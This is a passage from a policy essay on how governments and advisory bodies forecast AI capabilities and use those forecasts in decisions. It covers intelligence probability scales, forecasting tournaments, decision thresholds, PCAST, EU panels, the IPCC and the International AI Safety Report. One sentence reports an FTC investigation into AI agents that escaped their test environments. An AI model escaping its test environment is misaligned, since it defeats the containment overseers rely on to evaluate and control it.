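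It is unclear whether the committee has met. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had set it up or that it had met. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce either, so this is only weak evidence that neither has happened. Congress provided no dedicated staff or budget, and the committee may meet only three or four times before its report is due. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will send subordinates, who would write something that satisfies Congress and postpone the difficult disagreements.

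Congress can make that less likely by asking questions. *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) contains a letter of 3 March in which Banks, an Indiana Republican, requested a briefing within 60 days. He wrote that nobody knows whether progress will be fast or slow, and that the department should prepare for a variety of possibilities. He also asked how well the department can predict the abilities of Chinese models before their release. It could answer with a table of its past predictions and the results.

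The committee's strength is that its members can change budgets, training and doctrine. But they are not forecasters, and in a few meetings they can do little more than choose among other people's estimates. The armed services also compete for any money the committee's conclusions might redirect, so they have a stake in the estimates they provide. Section 1535 does not require probabilities or resolution criteria, and it does not define AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's definition, under which AGI matches or exceeds human abilities "across any task". The same evidence could lead the committee to dates years apart, depending on whether it chose that definition or one that covers only most economically useful work.

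### What "unlikely" means in London and Washington

Intelligence agencies already have rules for stating how likely something is. British analysts follow the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), which sets out a "probability yardstick" of seven terms. American analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

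| British term | Range | American term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more | Almost certain | 95–99% |

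An event with a 40 per cent chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The British scale also has gaps between its ranges, so an analyst who estimates 22 per cent has to round up or down.

The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment prefers words because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 per cent would look too precise. Using words barely worsens the Brier score. If a reader takes the American "unlikely" to mean 32.5 per cent, the middle of its range, the expected score is worse by at most 0.125², or about 0.016. Words do more harm when a decision depends on where the probability falls within the range. If a measure is worth taking only above a probability of 30 per cent, a minister in Britain or the United States cannot tell from "unlikely" whether to take it. Analysts could solve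 this by putting their own figure next to the word. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines in 1976.

Vague reports are much easier to misread. Experienced analysts read American intelligence reports from 2012 to 2014 and estimated the probability that each report implied for particular events. Their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more on 22 of the 83 questions that at least two analysts answered.

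Both systems separate likelihood from confidence, which is how solid the basis for an estimate is. A 20 per cent estimate justifies the same bet today whether it comes from one heavily redacted company report or from years of public test results. But the estimate based on the company report is more likely to change when somebody sees the redacted material, so obtaining that material is worth some effort.

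The American directive also requires analysts to describe a source's access, motivation and possible bias, and to explain how a judgement differs from the previous one. Under those rules, whoever supplied von der Leyen's "already next year" would have had to note that the executives cited for it had a financial interest. ODNI also says analysts should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong. The same principle should apply to officials deciding whether to account for AI in a seven-year budget.

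### Forecasting tournaments

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, paid five university teams to find better ways of forecasting world events, in a programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). Volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. That example comes from *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, a chapter by members of the Good Judgment Project, the winning team.

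The Good Judgment Project beat the official control group by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second, according to figures quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The same paper reports that the project beat a prediction market of professional analysts with access to classified information by 25 or 30 per cent. That comparison mixes the quality of the forecasters with the way the project combined their answers, so it does not establish that well-informed amateurs know more than intelligence analysts. IARPA (2017) concluded more modestly that averaging the forecasts of people with the best records beats relying on individuals.

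After averaging the forecasts, the project pushed the result towards 0 or 100 per cent. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* gives the examples of 80 per cent becoming 95 and 30 becoming 15. Both changes are close to squaring the odds, which would turn 4 to 1 (80 per cent) into 16 to 1 (94 per cent). This makes sense when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence, because each is more cautious than they would be with all of it. It is risky for AI, where forecasters mostly read the same charts. Squaring the odds would have turned the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent for an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad into about 1 in 1,800.

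The prediction market inside the American agencies also let researchers check the agencies' written reports. They turned 41 reports into 99 questions and compared the market's probabilities, which could be scored, with those that experienced readers took from the text. The market's probabilities missed the outcome by 30 percentage points on average, and the readers' estimates missed by 42. Telling the readers to allow for recent news narrowed the gap only slightly. Neither method was especially accurate, and both put the probability of events too high.

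A tournament can become unpopular with the people it scores. Arc Digital reported that the American agencies no longer had an active tournament, and that Philip Tetlock, who led the winning team, suspected this was because the contests had exposed how inaccurate experienced professionals were. His explanation is plausible, though he has a stake in it.

Britain started its own tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. According to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts in the first year. They used only public information, about 200 took part regularly each month, and the site ranked them by accuracy. INFER (2023), an American forecasting programme, announced that it and Cosmic Bazaar, which by then had 2,000 forecasters, would post identical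 questions on subjects including AI. INFER published scores for its own participants on those questions, but those with the best scores had answered only about six each. Cosmic Bazaar's results are not public, according to Arc Digital, so outsiders cannot tell how well its participants forecast AI.

Superforecasters were no better than subject experts across the 38 questions that the Forecasting Research Institute scored, so a government would want to see scored forecasts from its own pool before relying on it. The Government Office for Science could still find an untested pool useful, and could ask it for the probability that AI reaches each of the three levels of ability by 2030. The office would first have to write a resolution criterion for "most cognitive tasks", and would probably learn something from trying.

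### When 10 per cent and 40 per cent lead to the same decision

Suppose preparing for some AI capability costs £1 billion and would avert a loss of £20 billion if the capability arrives. Preparing is worthwhile if the probability of arrival is above 5 per cent, which is the cost divided by the loss. At 10 per cent, the expected saving is £2 billion, a net gain of £1 billion. At 40 per cent, the net gain is £7 billion. Two advisers with those estimates should give the minister the same recommendation, even though they disagree a great deal about AI.

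The wording of a forecast could easily hide a risk that justifies precautions. On the British yardstick, 10 per cent is "highly unlikely", and many ministers would stop reading there. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a survey in which dozens of current and former American officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10 per cent or more. These officials could believe that precautions are worth paying for without thinking the outcome likely.

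The calculation assumes that the capability will cause the loss if the government has not prepared, that preparation averts all of the loss and has no other benefit, and that the government cannot postpone the decision. It also ignores other uses for the money. If the Treasury has projects that return £3 for every £1 spent, preparation must match that return, and the threshold rises to 15 per cent. A government that could not easily absorb a £20 billion loss should prepare at probabilities below 5 per cent, for the same reason that people insure their houses.

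If preparation averts only a quarter of the loss, the threshold is 20 per cent, and the two advisers disagree about what to do. The adviser at 40 per cent would still go ahead with a measure that averted only a seventh of the loss. The government should therefore find out how well the preparation works before the advisers argue at length about timelines.

Being able to wait changes the answer more. Suppose a test in a year will show whether the capability is coming. If it is, a government that waited has a 20 per cent chance of being too late to prepare, in which case it suffers the full loss but hasn't spent the £1 billion. Otherwise it prepares in time. Spending £100 million now on groundwork, such as drafting contracts and training staff, would cut the chance of being too late to 5 per cent. The table gives the expected cost of each plan, including any loss.

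| Plan | If the probability is 10% | If the probability is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | £2.0bn | £8.0bn |
| Prepare now | £1.0bn | £1.0bn |
| Wait for the test | £0.48bn | £1.92bn |
| Do the groundwork, then wait for the test | £0.30bn | £0.88bn |

The two advisers agree again when groundwork is an option, but without it the one who puts the probability at 10 per cent should recommend waiting and the one who puts it at 40 per cent should recommend preparing now. This result depends on the invented figures. If waiting without groundwork carried a 50 per cent chance of being too late, it would cost slightly more than £1 billion even at a probability of 10 per cent, and both advisers should prefer preparing at once to waiting without groundwork.

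### Triggers

Waiting makes sense only if the government will act when the result comes in. A trigger is an observable result, agreed in advance, that sets off a policy step. ICD 203 already directs American intelligence analysts to do part of this work by identifying indicators that would change their judgements. A trigger also commits someone to act, so it needs a named official and a budget.

Officials have to set a trigger well below the level that worries them, because preparation takes time. Suppose a ministry needs a year to prepare for AI agents with a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. At METR's faster doubling time of 131 days, the horizon grows almost sevenfold in a year, so the trigger has to be about 23 hours. At the slower doubling time of 197 days, the trigger could be about 44 hours, but a cautious ministry would choose the lower one.

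But METR's published tasks give unreliable measurements at either level, and the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide enough to include both. The ministry would need a harder test, or a trigger based on something easier to observe. For network security, it could use the version of Zero Energy in which the model starts outside the network. If a model broke in on more than half its attempts, for example, every department would have 90 days to meet a stricter security standard.

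Governments can set sensitive triggers for cheap, reversible steps, because a false alarm wastes little. Expensive steps, such as building a power station, should wait for several results or for confirmation by a second testing body, because a single result may be noisy.

A trigger also fails if nobody publishes the measurement. The American testing centre reportedly stopped reporting on leading models in June 2026, and companies may keep their strongest models to themselves. A government that had promised to act on a published result would then do nothing, however fast AI improved. It can guard against this by setting a default date. For example, if no adequate test has taken place by the end of June, the groundwork starts anyway. That also gives a developer that opposes the policy less reason to delay the test.

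### Whether policy needs timelines at all

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation and argued that people and organisations, more than AI's capabilities, will set the pace of social change. Narayanan and Kapoor had called AI "normal" in an earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, but they were not dismissing the technology, since they counted electricity and the internet as normal too.

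Their main example is medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. People who expect rapid transformation tend to ignore the trials, while sceptics tend to cite them without going further. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to ask whether they can make testing faster and more efficient. They also want much more work on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI, which they consider the most neglected defence. Much of that work would be worth doing whether AGI arrived in 2030 or 2050.

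This argument also affects the threshold. The £20 billion example assumed that the capability would certainly cause the loss. If slow adoption means the capability has only a one in four chance of causing the loss within the planning period, the threshold rises from 5 to 20 per cent. The adviser at 10 per cent should then oppose preparing, while the adviser at 40 per cent should still support it. An estimate of how quickly organisations will adopt AI can therefore matter as much as a forecast of its capabilities.

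But slow institutions are also a reason to want timelines, because the longer an institution takes to change, the further ahead it has to look. A drugs regulator that could change its rules in a month would hardly need a forecast, but one that needs six years to reform its trials has to know whether AI will be producing many more promising drugs in four years or in fifteen. In the first case it should have started two years ago, and in the second it can work on something else for nine years.

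Some effects also face few of these bottlenecks. A criminal gang can use a new model to break into a hospital's network without going through procurement, and an AI company can use a model in its own research long before a ministry has approved a chatbot. Kapoor and colleagues expect institutions to set the pace of AI's effects, but they are still testing whether AI can automate AI research. They want early warning of the effects, among other things, which is much the same reason a government would have for tracking capability. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents had written, and the team plans to repeat the exercise regularly with better models.

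Officials can check how much a policy depends on timelines by changing the assumed date and seeing whether their recommendation changes. Fixing known weaknesses in government networks is worth doing whether AI matches human experts in 2028 or 2040. The number of translators to train, or the size of a power station for data centres, could depend heavily on which date is right, so a ministry should pay for a good forecast for those decisions.

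## Advisory councils and chief scientists

A minister who wants to know what AI will be able to do in 2030 will probably first ask the government's existing advisers, such as a council, an academy or a chief scientist. These advisers decide which of other people's forecasts to believe and rarely make their own. The answer the minister gets therefore depends a good deal on who chose the advisers and who wrote the question.

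### Five channels compared

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) consists of volunteers from outside the US federal government who advise the White House. The US National Academies are private non-profit bodies, the oldest of which Congress chartered in 1863. Britain relies heavily on one person, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who advises the prime minister and cabinet. In the European Commission's Scientific Advice Mechanism, seven chief scientific advisors work from evidence reviews by Europe's academies. The EU's AI Act added a scientific panel of independent experts to help the AI Office supervise general-purpose models.

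| | Who appoints | Who sets the question | Who may sit | Who sees the draft | Does the public see the advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAST | The president | Mostly the White House | Up to 24 people from outside the federal government | Members and drafting staff | Usually |
| National Academies | The Academies, after public comment on the names | Congress or an agency, in agreement with the Academies | Unpaid experts | Outside reviewers, before the sponsor | Almost always |
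| UK chief adviser | The government, by open competition | Ministers and the adviser | One scientist, as a civil servant | Officials and sometimes ministers | Reports yes, private advice no |
| EU Scientific Advice Mechanism | The Commission, from an independent committee's shortlist | Mostly the Commission | Seven scientists, in a personal capacity | Peer reviewers and invited experts | Yes |
| AI Act panel | The Commission, after an open call | The AI Office, though the panel can raise alerts itself | Up to 60 experts independent of AI providers | Panel members and the AI Office | The Act does not require it for alerts |

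The National Academies do the most to keep a sponsor from shaping the findings, but they are slow. Congress asked them for a study of AI and the workforce in a law passed at the start of 2021. They published it in November 2024, and it covered systems that had not existed when Congress asked. Even during an 18-month study, the time horizon of the best models would grow about eighteenfold at the faster of METR's two doubling times.

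Britain's chief scientific adviser can answer a minister's question the same day, but outsiders rarely learn the answer. The Government Office for Science published its five AI scenarios for 2030 without probabilities. If the adviser has told the prime minister which scenario to expect, nobody outside government can check how good that judgement was.

Scientific advisors are of little use for forecasting if nobody asks them for a forecast. The Commission had seven chief scientific advisors when von der Leyen's speechwriters needed a source for her "already next year" claim. Its later reply, as L'Indipendente described it, named three executives and a professor instead. The advisors had published an opinion on AI in April 2024, but it was about helping European scientists use the technology.

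The AI Act's panel has the strictest rule on company ties, because its members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The panel loses some inside knowledge as a result, but it can partly make up for this by asking the Commission to demand information from a developer. This lets the panel see the developer's evidence without having the developer's staff help interpret it. The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level.

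The panel has weaknesses too. AI companies fund or part-employ many of the best-informed academics, so the Commission would have few experts to choose from if it interpreted independence strictly, while a loose interpretation would defeat the purpose of requiring it. The panel's alerts also concern models that already exist. The Act does not oblige the panel to estimate what models will be able to do in 2030, although its members would be well placed to try.

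### PCAST's first 13 members

On 25 March 2026 the White House announced the first 13 members of Donald Trump's new President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). One was a university scientist, the physicist John Martinis of the University of California, Santa Barbara (Taylor, 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*). The other 12 were current or former technology executives and investors. Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* put their combined wealth at more than $900 billion.

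Eight of them come from companies that build AI models, supply computing power or finance the industry: Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, Michael Dell of Dell Technologies, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Two more, Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard, run nuclear energy companies that hope to sell power to data centres.

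| Council | Members counted | University scientists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's first term (Taylor) | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| Biden (Scientific American) | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| Trump's second term, March 2026 | 13 | 1 | 8% |

Scientific American excluded the chair from its count of the first-term council and found 7 academics out of 13, almost the same share. *Billionaires, chip makers and one physicist* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) added that 20 of the 30 people on Biden's council belonged to the National Academies.

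Industry has long had seats on the council. Su served under Biden and Dell under George W. Bush. But most industry members of earlier councils were not chief executives. Taylor reports that only two of the seven in Trump's first term were, while the other five were heads of research or chief technology officers. This matters for capability forecasts because a head of research has usually seen the test results and does not have to reassure shareholders every quarter.

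The balance could change, since the White House said in March that it would appoint more members. If Trump gave all 11 remaining seats to university scientists, they would hold 12 of the council's 24 seats, still a slightly smaller share than in his first term.

Subcommittees do much of the council's work, and staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre in Washington, largely prepare the reports, according to Scientific American. Relying on staff gives some protection against self-interested advice from members, though members still decide what to approve. Biden's council made at least some of those decisions in public. According to its minutes (PCAST, 2025), members discussed a report on AI in research at a livestreamed meeting in April 2024 before approving it. Two of that council's three co-chairs came from universities. The new co-chairs are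 David Sacks, a venture capitalist, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

Sacks said the council would make recommendations to ensure that America "leads—and wins—in artificial intelligence". A council with that aim can still forecast accurately, but it will welcome some forecasts more than others. A forecast that AI progress will soon slow would weaken the case for a race, and one that the next models will be hard to control would strengthen the case for restricting them.

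### "Super Intelligence" and the 120-day task force

Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order also gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition.

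The new name makes official forecasts harder to score. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds humans at almost everything, while the order applies the term to all AI, including software that sorts email. A forecast that super intelligence will arrive by 2030 has therefore already come true as one federal agency uses the term, though it may never come true in the researchers' sense. A definition from Kratsios would help if it specified a testable level of ability. If it only attaches the new label to the old legal definition of AI, officials will have to ask what the term means in every forecast they read.

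Five days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it had no statutory authority or budget and answered to Trump and his chief of staff. Its leaders are the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton; the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson; the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael; and the government's personnel director, Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen's investment firm. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would also take part.

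The administration had strongly hinted at the conclusions it wanted. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) put one of the task force's aims in its headline. Days earlier, Vance had said that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Ferguson's role, however, gives him a reason to examine the companies' claims closely, because the FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments. The investigation also gives the companies a reason to say less.

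*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day window. The window closes on 12 February 2027. At the meeting, the task force agreed to commission a report from PCAST on AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael would build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and hacks. Members did not discuss new laws or rules.

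The task force's leaders have since warned companies publicly against "delayed notification" of incidents, but PCAST did not appear to have published a report on AI risk by early December. Only 51 of the 120 days had passed by 5 December, so the lack of a report is not evidence about the council's diligence. The council's first recommendations also do not appear to have come out, although Rock-Torcivia wrote on 30 March that they were due within 90 days, which would have meant late June.

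The commission leaves out AI's ability to develop itself, which a forecaster would probably put first. In October Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, predicted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that if the government let AI companies define safety, they would measure whether AI can develop itself automatically, how capable it is in cyber, biology and chemistry, and how controllable it is. The task force's three areas cover most of that list but not self-development, and they include no request for dates or probabilities. The council could and should cover self-development under "model control", because how fast AI improves AI largely determines how soon the other risks grow.

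The council also has no biologist among its first 13 members, although biosecurity is one of the three areas. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, complained about this in March, seven months before the task force asked for the report. The drafting staff can call in biologists. The council could ask the Commerce Department's testing centre for measurements on cybersecurity. The centre's officials now report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

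### Executives as members and as witnesses

Executives know things that academics can only guess at. Huang can see how many chips customers have ordered for the next year or two, which is about the best leading indicator of computing power. Zuckerberg and Brin can ask to see their companies' unreleased models. Some members are also distinguished engineers. Laura Greene, a physicist who sat on Biden's council, called Martinis and Su "outstanding, both in science and technology".

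Access to the president is another advantage. Deborah Stine, who staffed the council under Barack Obama, said that a council reflecting the president's priorities can gain "direct access and influence at the highest levels of decision-making". Even an excellent report from the National Academies can go unread in the White House, but Trump is less likely to ignore a warning from people he chose himself.

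In a statement that Rock-Torcivia quoted, Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that nearly every member "has a direct financial stake" in the policies the council advises on. Google, Meta and Nvidia had each given $1 million to Trump's inauguration. The companies have since grown closer to the administration. AIP's *The Week of Oct 12, 2026* (2026) reported that Trump gave Brin, Huang and Su the National Medal of Science at a summit where 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in computing credits and AI tools for government research. Nvidia pledged $1 billion of that and AMD $500 million. These ties don't make Huang's forecasts false, but they make it harder for an official to challenge them.

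The members' financial stakes would matter less if their interests conflicted, since a decision-maker can learn from advisers who lean in opposite directions. But their interests mostly do not conflict on regulation. Zuckerberg, who in September opposed slowing the most advanced models, is a member. Amodei, who called for the slowdown, and Altman and Musk, who supported him, were not among the 13. Meta, Nvidia and Google, three of the six companies that signed Trump's safety accord that month, each have a chief executive or co-founder on the council, while Anthropic and OpenAI have nobody. The council therefore knows the industry well but hears little of the disagreement within it.

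An official can still learn from the report of a council that dislikes regulation, particularly if the report is alarming, because a finding is stronger evidence when it goes against the council's own leaning. The same applies to a developer that says "not soon". A council of safety campaigners would provide stronger evidence if its report were reassuring.

A government can get most of the executives' knowledge without making them council members. A National Academies committee can invite executives to present evidence at an open session and then deliberate without them. Huang could tell such a committee how many chips he expects to ship without helping to write its conclusions. Governments can also recruit people who have left industry. Patrick Vallance ran research at the drug company GSK before he became Britain's chief scientific adviser in 2018, and that experience helped when the country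 needed vaccines. His remaining GSK shares drew criticism, so such appointments need their own rules.

Executives invited as witnesses may not come, or may say little when they do. A seat on the council gives them a reason to spend time on the government's question. Nguyen suggests a compromise for the industry body that he expects to set AI safety standards. Companies would be core members, a national laboratory or similar research centre would help choose what to measure, and public-interest groups could object publicly when the companies rejected their advice. PCAST could easily adopt the last part by publishing any member's dissent with the report.

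### A Draghi report for AGI

In September 2023 Commission President von der Leyen announced that she had asked Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, to report on the EU's competitiveness. His report, delivered a year later, is Europe's best-known recent advice and has dominated the EU's economic debate since, but it came through none of the five channels. Negele and colleagues want the Commission president to request an "AGI Preparedness Report" on the same model.

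The report's proposed mandate contains three questions: how Europe can benefit economically from AGI and remain sovereign, how it can prepare its institutions and societies for rapid change, and how it can strengthen international stability. All three are based on the possibility that AGI is coming, but none is about when. That is defensible, since much preparation is worthwhile even at modest probabilities. But the report's author could not say how much to spend on power stations or retraining without estimating a date, so the report would need a forecast whether or not the mandate mentioned one.

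One prominent author can write more bluntly than a committee and can get meetings with heads of government. A one-year report is also faster than many National Academies studies. But governments may not act on the report: a year after Draghi's appeared, the European Policy Innovation Council, a think tank, counted only about 11 per cent of his recommendations as fully implemented. The timing is also awkward for the EU, because a report that von der Leyen commissioned in January 2027 and received a year later would arrive just as the 2028 to 2034 budget began.

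Choosing the author would be harder than it was in 2023. Draghi had spent his career on the subject and had run two of the institutions involved. Almost everyone with comparable standing in AI has already said publicly how soon they expect AGI and whether they fear it. Von der Leyen's choice of author would therefore largely determine the forecast, and she has a forecast of her own to defend. She could appoint two people with opposing public views and ask them to write the chapter on timelines together, giving separate probabilities wherever they disagreed.

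The author would then have to choose sources, and could start with the proposal's own method. Negele and colleagues found their roughly 300 documents through keyword searches and existing bibliographies. They favoured sources that addressed their questions directly, offered analysis instead of pure speculation, met basic standards of expertise or transparency, and added something distinctive. These tests are sensible, and an executive's unsupported prediction would fail at least one. But they don't cover what a source stands to gain. A careful technical report from a developer would pass all four, even if the company had chosen which results to include.

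The tests also do not include a check that sources are independent, so a reviewer could count the same forecast twice. The Commission president's sentence about 2026 is now in the literature because Negele and colleagues quote it in their introduction as a sign of how political leaders talk about AI. An author would need to trace each date back to whoever first estimated it. The review's core was also limited to publications in English, which is a serious gap for a report on geopolitics because many of the strongest open-weight models come from China.

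These problems are easy to remedy. The author could publish a table of every forecast the report relied on, with its date, its resolution criterion, the person who first made it and what that person gains if governments believe it. The AI Act's panel could check the parts of the report based on confidential information from developers, and the chief scientific advisors could send the draft to outside reviewers. The Draghi model requires none of this, so von der Leyen would have to write it into the mandate before the author started work.

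## International assessment panels

An AGI report that von der Leyen commissioned would have little influence in Washington or Beijing. When governments want a review of the evidence that even their rivals can accept, they usually turn to an assessment panel, a group of experts that reviews published research and reports which conclusions the research supports. The best-known panel covers climate change, and two now cover AI.

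### How the IPCC writes a report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has 195 member governments, but volunteer scientists write its reports. Each report starts with scoping, in which experts draft an outline of the questions to cover, and the governments approve it. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and a committee of scientists elected by the governments chooses among them. For the sixth assessment, finished in 2023, the committee picked 721 of about 2,900 nominees.

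Outside experts review the first draft of an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) report. Experts and governments both review the second, along with a draft summary for policymakers. The authors have to respond to every comment, and review editors check that they did. The 2021 volume on physical science drew more than 78,000 comments.

Authors describe their certainty on two scales. Confidence, from "very low" to "very high", reflects how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. Likelihood is a probability. "Likely" means at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 and "virtually certain" at least 99. British intelligence analysts stop using "likely" at 75 per cent, so an official who reads both kinds of report has to remember which scale applies.

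The IPCC can also give probabilities when the outcome depends on choices that nobody can predict. It gives a range of warming for each emissions scenario without estimating how likely the scenario is. In the middle scenario of the 2021 report, for example, warming by the end of the century is very likely to be between 2.1 and 3.5°C. If emissions follow that path, scientists will be able to check the forecast.

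Finally, government delegates approve each line of the summary by consensus. The authors attend and can refuse wording that contradicts the full report. The whole process typically takes five to seven years, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024).

The process is slow, but it commits governments to the findings. In 2021 they approved the statement that it is "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the planet, so a delegate who disputed this at later climate talks would have been contradicting her own government. This commitment has limits. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, but two months later the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait stopped a UN conference from "welcoming" the report.

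Approval also affects the content. In 2014, delegates approving a summary removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, because the grouping could have influenced negotiations over who should reduce emissions. The charts stayed in the full report, which far fewer ministers read. Pouget and colleagues mention a broader accusation that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. Approval has become harder as climate politics has become more divided, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026).

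### "Least drama" and the replies

Scientists may be cautious even when no government is pressing them to be. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tended to favour less dramatic predictions. They blamed the profession's norms of restraint and scepticism, which make an alarming claim riskier for a researcher's reputation than a dull one.

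One of their examples was sea level, which had risen faster than the IPCC's central projections. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, excluding any future rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because scientists had no agreed way to model them. The IPCC disclosed this, but anyone who quoted only the range was giving a forecast that assumed no such changes.

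Other evidence suggests the opposite bias, or none. John Fyfe and colleagues found in 2013 that climate models had simulated about twice as much warming as was observed over the previous 20 years. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues examined 17 temperature projections published from 1970 to 2007. Ten were consistent with observations, rising to 14 when the researchers corrected for the modellers' assumptions about emissions and other influences on the climate. The IPCC also had to withdraw an exaggerated claim in 2010 that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035.

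This evidence fits the claim that climate scientists' forecasts come out too low when they leave out a process they cannot model. It does not support the broader claim that climate scientists are always too cautious. The obvious equivalent in AI is AI that speeds up AI research. Forecasters disagree about how to model it. A panel that simply extends past trends will miss any future acceleration, and so could make a dismissal error without any government asking it to.

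### The International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with support from 28 countries and the EU. Governments do not approve its text. Yoshua Bengio, one of the four people the European Commission later cited for von der Leyen's claim, chairs the report. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

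More than 30 people wrote the second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, which gave technical feedback but could not overrule the writers. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also reviewed a draft. The secretariat is in the UK AI Security Institute, according to the Office of the Chair of the report, so the British government still provides much of the support.

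The 2026 edition spends twelve pages on what AI might be able to do by 2030. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that progress will slow, continue at its current rate or "accelerate dramatically", and they see "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely". They give dates for one trend, the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. Agents succeeded 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take people 30 minutes, and if that length kept doubling every seven months, it would reach several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. Bengio and colleagues do not say how likely the trend is to continue.

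The probabilities in those pages come from surveys conducted by others. In a pilot study, the median AI forecasting expert gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024. The median superforecaster gave an 8 per cent chance.

Some of the forecasts already look too slow. Starting from 30 minutes in February 2026 and doubling every seven months, the trend would have reached 3.1 hours in about August 2027, but METR reported that figure in May 2026. The edition also quotes experts whose median forecast was a score of 75 per cent by AI on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2030. By July 2026 the best published score was 88 per cent. The two figures may cover different sets of problems, but the 88 per cent includes harder, research-level ones, so the forecast was probably still too slow.

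The edition is also inconsistent about computing power. Its key points say that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, while the main text extends the current trend to get roughly 3,000-fold. Fivefold annual growth would produce the first figure in three years and the second in five. An official planning electricity supply could therefore quote the edition accurately and still be off by a factor of about 25.

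### The OECD's four scenarios

Bengio and colleagues took their scenarios for 2030 from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper that Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote for the OECD. Each scenario comes with a historical precedent.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Passenger aircraft speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
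| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can use a computer and correct some of its own errors | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
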